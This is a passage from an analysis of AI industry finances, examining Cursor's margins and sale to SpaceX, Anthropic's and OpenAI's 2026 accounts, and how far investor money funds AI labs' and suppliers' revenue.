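| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | $65m | Asplund |
| April 2025 | $200m | Asplund |
| November 2025 | $1bn | The Information |
| March 2026 | $2.7bn | The Information |
| June 2026 | about $4bn | Asplund |

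These figures are run-rates, which deserve some suspicion. Garfinkle (2025) warned in *As AI investors fret over ROI, these startups attracted serious cash* that some AI companies pad theirs with trials and one-off deals. But customers' payment records also show growth at Cursor. Spending on Cursor by customers of Brex, another corporate-card company, rose every month in 2025 and by 1,000% over the year.

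Cursor's gross margin was −23% in the quarter that ended in January 2026, according to The Information, so it spent $123 to deliver every $100 of sales. Asplund gives a run-rate of about $1.2 billion for the end of 2025, which implies roughly $300 million of quarterly sales and $370 million of direct costs. The gap was wider if Cursor booked some of its token spending as marketing. Business Engineer's rough split, in which $60 of a $100 payment goes to the lab, clearly doesn't match Cursor's results that quarter.

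Even under the sales-first rule, which favours Cursor most, investors paid nearly a fifth of its direct costs. No other application company's published figures support such a firm conclusion.

A rough check on the whole of 2025 supports the same conclusion. Linear interpolation between the reported run-rates suggests that Cursor earned about $500 million that year. If it was one of the two customers that each paid Anthropic about $550 million, as Nuñez (2025) and others have implied, it paid one supplier more than it earned from all its users. But a −23% margin for the full year would put direct costs at about $615 million, leaving about $65 million for OpenAI, Google and Cursor's own servers. That seems too little, so at least one of these estimates is probably inaccurate.

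Cursor had plenty of money to cover the shortfall. It raised $2.3 billion in November 2025 at a valuation of $29.3 billion. Fortune (2026) found in SpaceX's prospectus that Cursor's maker, Anysphere, ended its financial year with $2.7 billion in cash and about $550 million in liabilities. The November round alone could have covered a gap of $70 million a quarter between sales and direct costs for eight years, assuming no growth and no spending on staff.

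By late April 2026 the gross margin had turned positive. Large corporate contracts led the improvement, according to Oninvest, a financial news site. Asplund, writing after SpaceX agreed to the purchase in June, still puts the margin at about −20%, but that looks like the winter figure. The Information gives more specific dates, and the company itself reported a positive gross margin. Neither source gives how far above zero the margin was. A margin of 5%, for example, would leave $5 of every $100 in revenue to pay for engineers, sales staff and the training of new models.

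### Why Cursor needed its own model

Anthropic, Cursor's main supplier, had also become its main competitor. In February 2025 it launched its own coding agent, Claude Code, which by Asplund's account overtook Cursor in annualised revenue late that year. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, cites Ramp data in which Cursor's market share fell from about 41% in June 2025 to 26% in May 2026, while its sales were multiplying.

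Cursor couldn't easily raise prices against a rival that made the models itself. Asplund reports that Cursor declared a state of emergency and put its effort into training its own model. It started from an open-weight model, which the developer had published for anyone to download and adapt. A company that does this skips the most expensive stage of training and pays for computing instead of paying a lab by the token. The research firm IDC (2026) argues that a good enough in-house model would make Cursor less dependent on a few suppliers and give it more control over its gross margin.

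Training at that scale takes a great many chips, which SpaceX had. It had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. In April SpaceX announced that it would either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for joint work. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) put the $60 billion price at 30 times Cursor's revenue, based on a run-rate of $2 billion, while Asplund put it at 15 times, based on $4 billion. If the deal had failed, Cursor would have received a $1.5 billion break-up fee and $8.5 billion for services, according to The Decoder. Either way, Cursor would no longer have needed venture capital to pay for tokens.

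### The same tokens, paid for by SpaceX

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, paying entirely in shares (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). Until then, Cursor's sales and its venture investors had funded its token bill. SpaceX then took the place of the venture investors, though programmers using Cursor would have noticed no change.

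SpaceX is a far richer backer. It held about $100 billion in cash and securities shortly before the deal closed, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports a third-quarter operating profit of $2.79 billion on revenue of $14.6 billion. That profit was about 40 times Cursor's winter shortfall of $70 million a quarter.

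Investors still help to support Cursor, but they are now the shareholders and lenders of SpaceX, a listed company. SpaceX's capital spending in the quarter was $19.6 billion, more than its entire revenue. Its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), shows $51.3 billion of cash at the end of September, twice the amount at the end of 2025, and SpaceX sold shares to the public in between. A slump in venture funding no longer directly threatens Cursor's ability to pay its bill, but a fall in SpaceX's share price might.

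Because of the purchase, an analyst who sorts a lab's customers into venture-backed and other companies could reclassify Cursor as not venture-backed in August 2026. The venture-backed share of the lab's revenue would then drop, perhaps by a lot, even though no customer's AI use had changed.

Some of the money Cursor pays Anthropic now comes back to Cursor's owner, SpaceX. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, with a reduced rate for the first two months, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). At the full rate, Anthropic's payments come to $3.75 billion in the third quarter, about half of the $7.56 billion that SpaceX's AI division took in. They come to $15 billion a year, nearly four times Cursor's annualised revenue in June, so Anthropic pays SpaceX far more than Cursor could be paying Anthropic. Either side can end the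 agreement on 90 days' notice.

OpenAI ended its agreement to supply Cursor two weeks after SpaceX bought the company, with effect from 12 November, because it didn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms of service. The job site Simplify, in a digest of press reports, says OpenAI had expected more than $1 billion a year from Cursor, based on sales in the spring. Cursor's founder, Michael Truell, replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic. If $1 billion bought 5% of the traffic, the rest would cost $19 billion at the same price, so the two figures can't measure the same thing. Traffic may include many cheap autocomplete requests, and OpenAI's number was a projection. Either way, OpenAI gave up revenue from a customer that had more money than ever to pay for its models.

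### Coatue on both sides

The investment firm Coatue co-led Cursor's $2.3 billion round with Accel, and three months later it co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round with GIC, a Singapore state fund. Nvidia took part in both rounds. These investments underlie the chain that 许 traces from Coatue through Cursor to Anthropic.

Every step in that chain happened, but nobody can trace how many of Coatue's dollars reached the end of it, because Cursor was also taking in about $1 billion a year from customers when it raised the money.

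Suppose that Cursor spent its sales revenue first, used investors' money only to cover the remaining gap of about $70 million a quarter, and paid all of that money to Anthropic. Cursor's investors together would then have contributed about $140 million in half a year, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The figure would be larger if Cursor's payments to Anthropic were split proportionally between sales revenue and investors' money.

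The loop also would not have made a good investment strategy. If $100 million of an investor's money reached a lab as a year's revenue, and the market valued the lab at 25 times revenue, the lab's value would rise by $2.5 billion. An investor with 1% of the lab would gain $25 million on paper, a quarter of what it put in. The gain would exceed $100 million only if the investor owned more than 4% (1/25) of the lab. Coatue had a simpler reason to back Cursor, whose valuation doubled between November and the SpaceX deal.

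The worry is harder to dismiss if it doesn't assume that investors are acting deliberately. An investor with shares in both Anthropic and a startup that buys from it sees Anthropic's sales rise and takes them as evidence of demand for AI in general, even though some of those sales are to the startup. It may then fund the next startup more readily. Coatue's two investments are consistent with this feedback loop, which was described earlier, but they don't establish that one caused the other.

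### Cognition, Replit and Lovable

Other application companies sell fast-growing products built on the labs' models. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin and in 2025 bought Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor. Replit and Lovable let people build software by describing it. Perplexity sells an AI search assistant. All are private and publish no accounts.

Asplund puts Windsurf's annualised revenue at $82 million in July 2025, when Google hired away much of Windsurf's team shortly before Cognition bought the company. Asplund puts Cognition's annualised revenue at $492 million in April 2026, when it was about a fifth of Cursor's size. If Cognition's gross margin had been as low as Cursor's lowest, it would have needed about $113 million a year from investors just to cover its direct costs.

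*Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports a Menlo Ventures estimate that independent coding companies, including Cursor, Cognition and Lovable, took in $10.1 billion from businesses in 2026. If we apply the same stress test to the whole group and assume that every company had a gross margin of −23% all year, their direct costs would have been $12.4 billion, and investors would have had to cover $2.3 billion of that. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised sales of about $70 billion. Under the sales-first rule, losses on coding tools can therefore explain only a few per cent of the labs' revenue, even on assumptions that were too pessimistic for Cursor by the spring.

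This could understate the problem in two ways. Some application companies outside coding may have worse margins, especially those with many free users. And a company with a positive gross margin may still need investors to pay its engineers.

### Who buys from the startups?

Even a startup's sales revenue can come indirectly from investors if its customers are startups too. The best evidence on who buys is *The AI Application Spending Report* (Moore, Andrusko and Amble, 2025), published by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). It ranks AI products by spending from June to August 2025 among more than 200,000 customers of Mercury, which provides banking to startups and other businesses. OpenAI ranked first, Anthropic second, Replit third, Perplexity twelfth and Cognition thirty-fourth. Cursor and Lovable were also in the top 50.

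Startups buy a lot of AI from other startups, but the ranking gives no dollar amounts, so it doesn't show how much of any seller's revenue comes from startups. It also leaves out companies that mainly sell cloud services and anything Mercury's customers paid for with other cards. a16z has invested in Cursor and Replit, and it gains if readers conclude that such products have found a market. The payments are still better evidence than a survey, and a16z's interest affects the commentary more than the order of the list.

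Replit earned about 15 times as much as Lovable from these customers, although Lovable ranked higher by web traffic. Moore and colleagues think Replit's product suits companies better. A fall in startup funding might therefore hurt two similar companies to very different degrees.

Cursor's customers are mostly businesses. The company directory Komo reports that enterprises provide about three-quarters of Cursor's revenue run-rate and that 64% of the Fortune 500 use it. Oninvest names Adobe, Samsung and BP as customers and cites a Reuters estimate that corporate sales bring in $2.6 billion a year. That averages $52,000 a year for each of the 50,000 businesses that Komo counts.

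These figures suggest that established companies pay for a large part of Cursor's sales from their own earnings. But "enterprise" can also include companies that have raised a lot of money from investors, such as OpenAI, Stripe, Brex and Ramp, which are among Cursor's best-known users. OpenAI was at one time both a supplier to Cursor and a customer.

The smaller a seller's own losses, the larger the share of its spending that its customers' investors cover. Take a company with $100 of sales and $160 of spending, which gets a quarter of its sales from startups that are half investor-funded. Its own investors cover $60 of the spending, or 38%, and its customers' investors cover $12.50, or 8%. If the company later breaks even by cutting its spending to $100, its own investors' share falls to zero and its customers' investors' share rises to 12.5%. An application company that improves its margins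 therefore still depends on investor funding to the extent that its customers do.

### Better margins and the labs' revenue

When a startup's gross margin improves, the labs can still sell more to it while depending less on its investors. Cursor was paying $123 in direct costs per $100 of sales in the winter, and $100 by the time it broke even. Over roughly the same months, its annualised revenue rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.7 billion. Its direct costs therefore grew from about $1.5 billion a year to $2.7 billion at the break-even point, when sales covered all of them.

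That works only while the startup keeps buying from the labs. Cursor expects SpaceX's chips to give it models that are "more economical to run" (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*), and SpaceX was training a model jointly with Cursor before the deal closed (Fortune, 2026). If Cursor moves most of its usage to its own models, its margin will rise because it will be buying less from Anthropic.

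The industry totals don't suggest that application companies are keeping a growing share of AI startups' revenue. In May 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had 87% of that revenue, or $13 billion of an annualised $15 billion, according to The Information's *'AI Native' Startups Pass $15 Billion in Annualized Revenue*. In the publication's later count, the two labs had 89% of nearly $80 billion. The other startups' revenue grew from about $2 billion to $9 billion between the two counts, but they still had to pay the labs out of that revenue.

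Most of the labs' growth in coding came from selling directly to programmers. In Menlo's estimates, as Rojas reports them, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex grew from about $1 billion in 2025 to $24 billion in 2026, while independent coding companies grew 2.9-fold. The independents' share of the market fell from roughly four-fifths to 30% in a year. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but Ramp's data also show Cursor losing market share. When a programmer switches from Cursor to Claude Code, Anthropic collects the whole fee. That payment no longer depends on Cursor's margin or investors, though it may not cover Anthropic's own costs.

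## Do AI companies sell their services below cost?

Investors still subsidise a programmer who pays Anthropic out of her own salary if the price doesn't cover the cost of her tokens. Whether it does depends on which costs one counts. A lab spends money on running its existing models for customers (called serving or inference), training the next model, and salaries, marketing and offices.

### A profit on each request and a loss overall

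Suppose two labs each answer 2 billion requests a year and charge 5 cents for each. They spend the same on training and everything else, except that Lab A's models are cheaper to run.

| Millions of dollars a year | Lab A (2 cents to serve a request) | Lab B (6 cents) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Serving | 40 | 120 |
| Training | 80 | 80 |
| Everything else | 30 | 30 |
| Result | −50 | −130 |
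| Result if requests double | +10 | −150 |

Both labs lose money overall. Lab A earns 3 cents on each request, so growth brings it closer to a profit, but growth increases Lab B's losses because it loses a cent on each request.

If investors withdrew, Lab A could stop training, keep its price and make $30 million a year from its existing model. Lab B would lose $50 million even without training, so its customers would have to pay more or go without. Only Lab B's investors are subsidising usage, since Lab A's are funding the training of a future model.

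Lab A couldn't stop training for long, though. Sacra notes that customers often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. Training is therefore partly a cost of keeping customers, so it makes sense to compare revenue with serving costs alone and with the combined cost of serving and training.

Leaked figures suggest that Anthropic was like Lab A in 2025. The anonymous *Private Company Research Note* gives a gross margin of 40% and training costs of $4.1 billion, based on press reports of internal documents. With revenue of $4.585 billion, Anthropic would have made a profit of $1.8 billion on serving, less than half of what it spent on training. The figures are second-hand but plausible, because they imply about $6.9 billion of serving and training costs for the year, and Anthropic's compute expense was $4.4 billion in the first nine months and still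 rising quickly.

### Anthropic's 2026 accounts

The table combines figures from Anthropic's amended prospectus. Compute expense for the first two quarters is calculated from the nine-month total and a ratio that Sacra gives for the second quarter. The 2026 figures are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

| Billions of dollars | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Nine months |
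| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | about 3.4 | about 5.6 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | 72 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents | 57 cents |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −13% | 19% | 15% | about 12% |

The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts. The first-quarter figure is inferred from an adjusted first-half profit of $1.6 billion, which *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes from The Register.

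Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on the $5.0 billion it spent on computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations with company shares. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion.

The rented computing is more relevant to the price of AI. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) compares Anthropic to an airline that leases planes. Anthropic orders most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays for it once it arrives, whether or not customers use it. In the second quarter, demand grew faster than capacity, and each extra dollar of revenue came with 32 cents of extra compute expense. In the third quarter, that figure rose to 80 cents.

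Some of that extra computing may have gone into training. But if most of it served customers, the newest usage earned far less than the average, and some of that usage may have lost money even though serving customers was profitable overall.

Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. Cash flow can be positive despite an operating loss because shares given to employees and charities count as expenses but use no cash. Anthropic also earned $2.4 billion of interest on its cash and investments, which were funded mostly by investors. American companies normally count interest in operating cash flow, and without it the total would be about $4 billion.

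### Why compute expense is not the cost of serving

Subtracting compute expense from revenue leaves 52% of revenue in the second quarter and 42% in the third. These figures could understate the gross margin, because compute expense includes training and free users, or overstate it, because they leave out other direct costs such as the cut that cloud companies keep on sales of Claude. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that the prospectus doesn't give the number of tokens Anthropic processed or the cost per token, which would help determine the gross margin. They want AI labs to report both, much as oil companies have to report barrels produced and the average cost of a barrel.

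Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts Anthropic's gross margin at roughly 50%, which the company expected to rise to 77% by 2028. These numbers came from projections Anthropic had shown investors.

Anthropic's total compute expense still sets an upper limit on what it spent on computing for its customers. Its revenue exceeded that total in every quarter of 2026, even with 10% of revenue added for the cloud companies' cut, the top of the range given earlier. In the first quarter, the weakest, the two costs together came to about $3.9 billion, against revenue of $4.7 billion. Customers as a group therefore paid more than the computing they used cost Anthropic.

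The same test would not have settled the question a year earlier, because Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2025 and had revenue of only $2.5 billion. Even so, it may have been serving customers at a profit then too.

The test covers all customers together, so some groups may pay less than they cost to serve. It also uses the prices Anthropic pays for computing, but some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders and could be charging it less than their own costs.

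### The $104 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104.0 billion, more than three times its revenue. About $94.3 billion of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes (loans that the company repays in shares) and similar instruments.

Suppose an investor lends a lab $100 million and will receive 10 million shares in return. At $10 a share, the lab owes $100 million. If investors become more optimistic about the lab and the price rises to $30, it owes shares worth $300 million and has to record a $200 million loss, although it pays no cash and will hand over the same 10 million shares.

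The notes do dilute earlier shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of a more valuable company. But that dilution has nothing to do with tokens, so the net loss doesn't show whether Anthropic charges enough for them. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already.

### OpenAI's accounts

The technology writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, giving it an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or $1.60 for each dollar of revenue. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, largely because of revalued financing instruments.

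OpenAI's sales have since grown faster than its losses. Revenue was $10.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second. The adjusted operating loss, which excludes pay in shares, rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion but fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Adding the third quarter's $2.6 billion of pay in shares brings that quarter's loss to about $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar of revenue.

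These losses are far larger than Anthropic's, but they don't prove that OpenAI loses money on serving. Its adjusted costs in the third quarter were about $20.9 billion, and revenue covered 48% of them. OpenAI therefore lost money on serving, like Lab B, only if serving took more than 48% of those costs. If it took less, OpenAI was like Lab A. The equivalent threshold for 2025 was 38%. OpenAI's reported totals don't show whether serving took more than these shares, and the answer may depend on whether free users are counted.

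### Free users

Suppose 3% of a chatbot's users pay $20 a month and cost $6 a month each to serve, while the other 97% pay nothing and cost 50 cents each. The lab makes $14 a month on each subscriber. But there are about 32 free users for every subscriber, and together they cost about $16 a month, so the lab loses about $2 a month per subscriber.

As with the coding tool, the gross margin depends on how the cost of serving free users is classified. It is 70% if that cost counts as marketing and about −11% if it counts as a direct cost. The subscriber's own usage isn't subsidised, since she pays more than three times what it costs, but she and the lab's investors together subsidise the free users.

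Free users add nothing directly to subscription revenue, so the cost of serving them can't inflate that revenue the way pricing subscriptions below cost can. If the lab closed its free service, its existing subscribers would still be paying, but revenue would suffer later because many subscribers start as free users.

The issue is bigger for OpenAI because most of ChatGPT's billion or more weekly users pay nothing. If a billion free users cost 50 cents a month each, the total would be $1.5 billion a quarter, or 7% of OpenAI's adjusted costs. At $2 a month each, it would be $6 billion, or 29%. Advertising covers little of this so far. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI's advertising business was on course for $1 billion a year, or about a dollar a year per weekly user. Anthropic has promised not to put advertisements in Claude, so it has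 to cover the cost of its free users entirely from other income.

### Flat fees and heavy users

The $200-a-month subscriber in the earlier example used about $330 worth of tokens at list price. Whether the lab loses money on him depends on how much of the list price goes on serving. If c is the serving cost per dollar of list price, U is the value of his tokens at list price and F is his fee, the lab loses money when

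c × U > F

If a dollar's worth of tokens costs $0.40 to serve (c = 0.4), serving this customer costs $132 and leaves a profit of $68 from the $200 fee. The fee would cover the cost of serving up to $500 worth of tokens.

People rarely use that much by typing, but software can. Suppose a user sets up an agent that reads 50,000 tokens of messages and files every ten minutes, day and night. It reads 216 million tokens in a month, which cost $864 at the list price of Claude Opus 5.5. At the same serving cost, the lab spends about $346 on this user and loses $146. (Anthropic charges less for text that a model reads repeatedly, so the real figures would be lower.)

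In April 2026, Anthropic stopped its subscriptions from covering OpenClaw, a change aimed at this sort of automated use. Tangermann reports that OpenClaw had strained Anthropic's systems and that the change affected millions of users. Cherny said that capacity was limited and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products and its metered service.

His explanation is consistent with a loss on OpenClaw users but doesn't require one. When computing is scarce, a token sold under a flat fee takes the place of one that another customer would have bought at list price, so a lab could make a small profit on its heaviest subscribers and still want to move them to metered billing. The change therefore shows that these users paid less than others would have, but not that they paid less than cost.

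Anthropic has also limited its exposure to heavy users. Its plans cap usage, and companies on its self-service Enterprise plan pay $20 or more per seat for access, plus the list price for every token, so the employer pays for heavy use.

Anthropic's accounts are still consistent with a loss on subscriptions, which brought in $6.9 billion over the nine months. If serving metered customers cost 15% of the $26.3 billion they paid, or $3.9 billion, and training cost $4.1 billion, the remaining $10.8 billion of compute expense went to subscribers and free users. That is well above what subscribers paid. If serving metered customers cost 30% instead, the remainder is $6.8 billion and subscriptions roughly break even at worst. Higher profits on metered sales could therefore hide larger losses on subscriptions in the company's totals.

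### Credits for startups

Cloud companies and labs also give startups credits, which work like vouchers for computing or tokens. Suppose a lab gives a startup $50,000 of credits, and the startup spends them on tokens that cost the lab $20,000 to serve. Revenue is what a seller expects to receive from its customer, so the lab records no revenue and a $20,000 cost. Like a free user, the startup still adds to the lab's token volume.

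Credits can make the startup look financially healthier than it is. For six months it pays almost nothing for AI, so its gross margin may be excellent. From the seventh month, it has to pay more than $8,000 a month or use less AI.

If the startup instead pays $50,000 and gets another $50,000 of credits free, the lab has in effect halved its price and records 50 cents of revenue for each dollar of tokens at list price. Ordinary discounts also reduce revenue rather than appearing as a separate expense. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that new price cuts and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

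Credits can create revenue when someone other than the startup pays. A cloud company might let startups spend its credits on a lab's models and pay the lab for that usage. The lab would record real revenue, but from the cloud company's budget for attracting customers. A lab could also accept shares in a startup as payment for tokens and record their value as revenue. That would resemble Lucent's sales on credit, since the lab would get cash only if it later found a buyer for the shares.

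### Zitron's case

Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, has argued for years that AI companies can't cover their costs. In *Exit Liquidity* (Zitron, 2026), published two days after Anthropic filed its prospectus, he argued that the second quarter made the company look better than it ever would again. Anthropic had since taken on more than $430 billion of obligations that it couldn't cancel.

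He had also attributed the profit forecast for that quarter to favourable accounting for computing costs, according to Augment Pulse. SpaceX's reduced rate for Anthropic is a specific reason for suspicion. It applied in May and June, and Analytics Drift's *Today's signal* points out that both months fell in the first profitable quarter.

The discount could account for the whole profit. The full rate is $1.25 billion a month, so if Anthropic paid nothing in those two months, paying in full would have added $2.5 billion to its costs and turned its $974 million operating profit into a loss of about $1.5 billion. The discount could not have been worth more than $2.5 billion, and Anthropic was probably getting less computing while SpaceX brought the service up to full capacity. But even with the extra $2.5 billion, Anthropic's compute expense would have been $8.1 billion, well below its revenue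 of $11.6 billion. Zitron has a point about the profit, but that doesn't show that customers paid less than the cost of serving them.

His case is stronger if training counts as a cost of staying in business, because a lab that makes money only before training is then selling at a loss. OpenAI may be doing so, but Anthropic made money by this measure in 2026, since its compute expense already includes training. If one also counts salaries, pay in shares and donations, Anthropic lost $1.3 billion over the nine months, or about 4 cents per dollar of revenue, so investors were covering a small part of its total costs.

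Zitron also accuses Anthropic of deliberately misleading investors. The company's amended filing five days later weakens that accusation, because it disclosed the third-quarter loss and the reasons for it more than two weeks before the shares began trading. However, the filing supports his view that the second quarter was unusually good.

*AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) estimates that the industry needs $3 trillion or more in revenue by the end of 2030 to pay for its data centres. Zitron puts the cost of 190 gigawatts of planned data centres at $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion. His own inputs of $80 billion to $100 billion a gigawatt give $15 trillion to $19 trillion, though developers may never build many of the planned sites. Tangermann reports a calculation by the research firm Gartner that, even with a 10% profit on every token, the industry would have to sell at least 50,000 times as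 many tokens by 2030.

These calculations are about whether AI can repay the investment in it, not whether today's prices are below cost. A lab can make money on each token and still sell too few to pay for its data centres, much as Exodus failed with half its space empty.

Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion under its purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. If its revenue stayed at the third quarter's pace, about $68 billion a year, it would fall slightly short of those payments even before other costs. Sacra estimates that sales had already reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October, which would leave about $10 billion for everything else.

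Anthropic could cover a shortfall for some time. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $81.3 billion in its November share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But the money would come from its shareholders. If customers didn't use all the new capacity, the cost of serving each one would also rise.

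## How much cloud and chip revenue is paid with the AI labs' investor money?

OpenAI's revenue covered only 48% of its costs in the third quarter of 2026, excluding pay in shares, and investors covered the rest. If all its suppliers received the same mix of money, 52 cents of every dollar OpenAI paid for computing came from investors. Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in 2026, so on the same assumption its suppliers received almost no investor money that year, though they certainly received some in 2025.

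The labs are therefore investor-funded startups too, though far larger than Cursor was. Unlike most startups, they often get funding from their biggest suppliers.

### Four pairs of supplier and lab

| Supplier and lab | Supplier's investment | Lab's promised purchases | Form of the investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About $13bn by October 2025 | $250bn | Partly credit for computing |
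| Nvidia and OpenAI | $30bn, announced in February 2026 | About 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems | Cash, with guarantees added later |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $18bn by June 2026 | At least $110.0bn | Cash, plus a credit facility |
| Google and Anthropic | Up to $40bn pledged | At least $121.3bn | Depends on Anthropic's performance |

OpenAI promised to spend the $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when the two companies renegotiated their partnership in October 2025. The news site Semafor had reported in 2023 that a large part of Microsoft's investment was credit for computing. A cloud company that pays for a lab's shares with credit can record sales as the lab uses the credit, although no cash arrives, much as Lucent did when it lent carriers the money to buy its switches. But OpenAI has promised Microsoft 19 times what Microsoft invested, so credit can't cover most of the promised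 spending.

Amazon invested its first $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon's credit facility for Anthropic is closer to vendor financing. It expires thirty months after Anthropic's stock market listing, in about May 2029. Anthropic has little reason to use it because it has more than $200 billion in cash after its share sale.

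Google's pledge depends on Anthropic reaching performance milestones, Catenaa reports. Outside lenders may finance some of the chips. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion in which a separate company buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The deal had not been confirmed as closed when Augment wrote about it. The chips' sellers get the lenders' money at once, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders over several years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promises to support their resale value. Apollo, whose economist drew attention to token spending paid for with venture capital, is one of the two firms arranging the debt.

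Nvidia and Microsoft have invested in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure. A year later, Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft was $44.9 billion.

It is harder to establish what the labs have bought so far than what they have promised to buy, but their accounts set upper limits. OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, so it can't have bought more than that from Microsoft that year. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026. At least $3.75 billion of this probably went to SpaceX, which leaves at most about $15 billion for all other suppliers combined. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that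 Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion. Nearly all the revenue from these partnerships is therefore still to come.

### What became of Nvidia's $100 billion plan

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Two months later the companies had still not signed a contract (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal 'still' isn't signed*). The $30 billion investment that OpenAI announced in February 2026 replaced this plan.

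Nvidia may not have paid all of that yet. In late July, it valued all its stakes in private companies at $47.9 billion, including about $9 billion of unrealised gains (Nvidia, 2026). It had therefore spent about $39 billion on these stakes, which include Anthropic and many smaller companies as well as OpenAI. It had promised another $25 billion of equity investments, some of them in AI developers.

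By then the two companies were discussing a different kind of support. In July, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion of debt for a data-centre campus in Ohio and help to finance $350 billion of chips. Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5% during the day. On 17 August the companies signed a deal that capped the guarantee at $105 billion (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*).

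SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, will own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same rent, then try to sell. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall. For example, if the guaranteed amount on one building is $10 billion, no tenant will pay the old rent, and the building sells for $7 billion, Nvidia pays $3 billion.

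Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays out under the guarantee. That promise is worth little if OpenAI is insolvent, which is one of the two events that trigger the guarantee. Dina's title is also overstated. Nvidia's filing describes support for "defined portions of lease and power payments", so the guarantee covers some of OpenAI's rent as well as the buildings' value.

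In return, the campus will use almost only Nvidia's equipment, similar to how Winstar had to buy most of its equipment from Lucent. Nvidia estimates in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that equipping the first 4.25 gigawatts once would bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, and it expects to replace the equipment several times over the lease. The guarantees start as buildings open from 2028, so they added nothing to Nvidia's sales in 2026.

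### SpaceX as supplier and customer

SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, and buys Anthropic's models through Cursor. The rental runs until May 2029, according to CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus, cited by youraireference.pages.dev (2026). Three years at the full rate would bring SpaceX about $45 billion, but it can count on only about $3.75 billion at any time because of the 90-day notice period.

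This trade is more like the telecom carriers' capacity swaps than vendor financing, since neither company needs to have invested in the other. Unlike the carriers, which sold each other equal amounts of the same product, SpaceX and Anthropic trade different products in very unequal amounts. Anthropic also had an obvious use for the capacity, because it was short of computing power when it signed.

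Investor money still enters Anthropic's deal to rent chips from SpaceX in other ways. Nvidia invested in xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, so some of Nvidia's money may have helped buy the chips that Anthropic rents. If SpaceX shareholders cover a loss at Cursor, part of that money passes to Anthropic, which can spend it on more computing from SpaceX.

### How much of Nvidia's revenue is circular?

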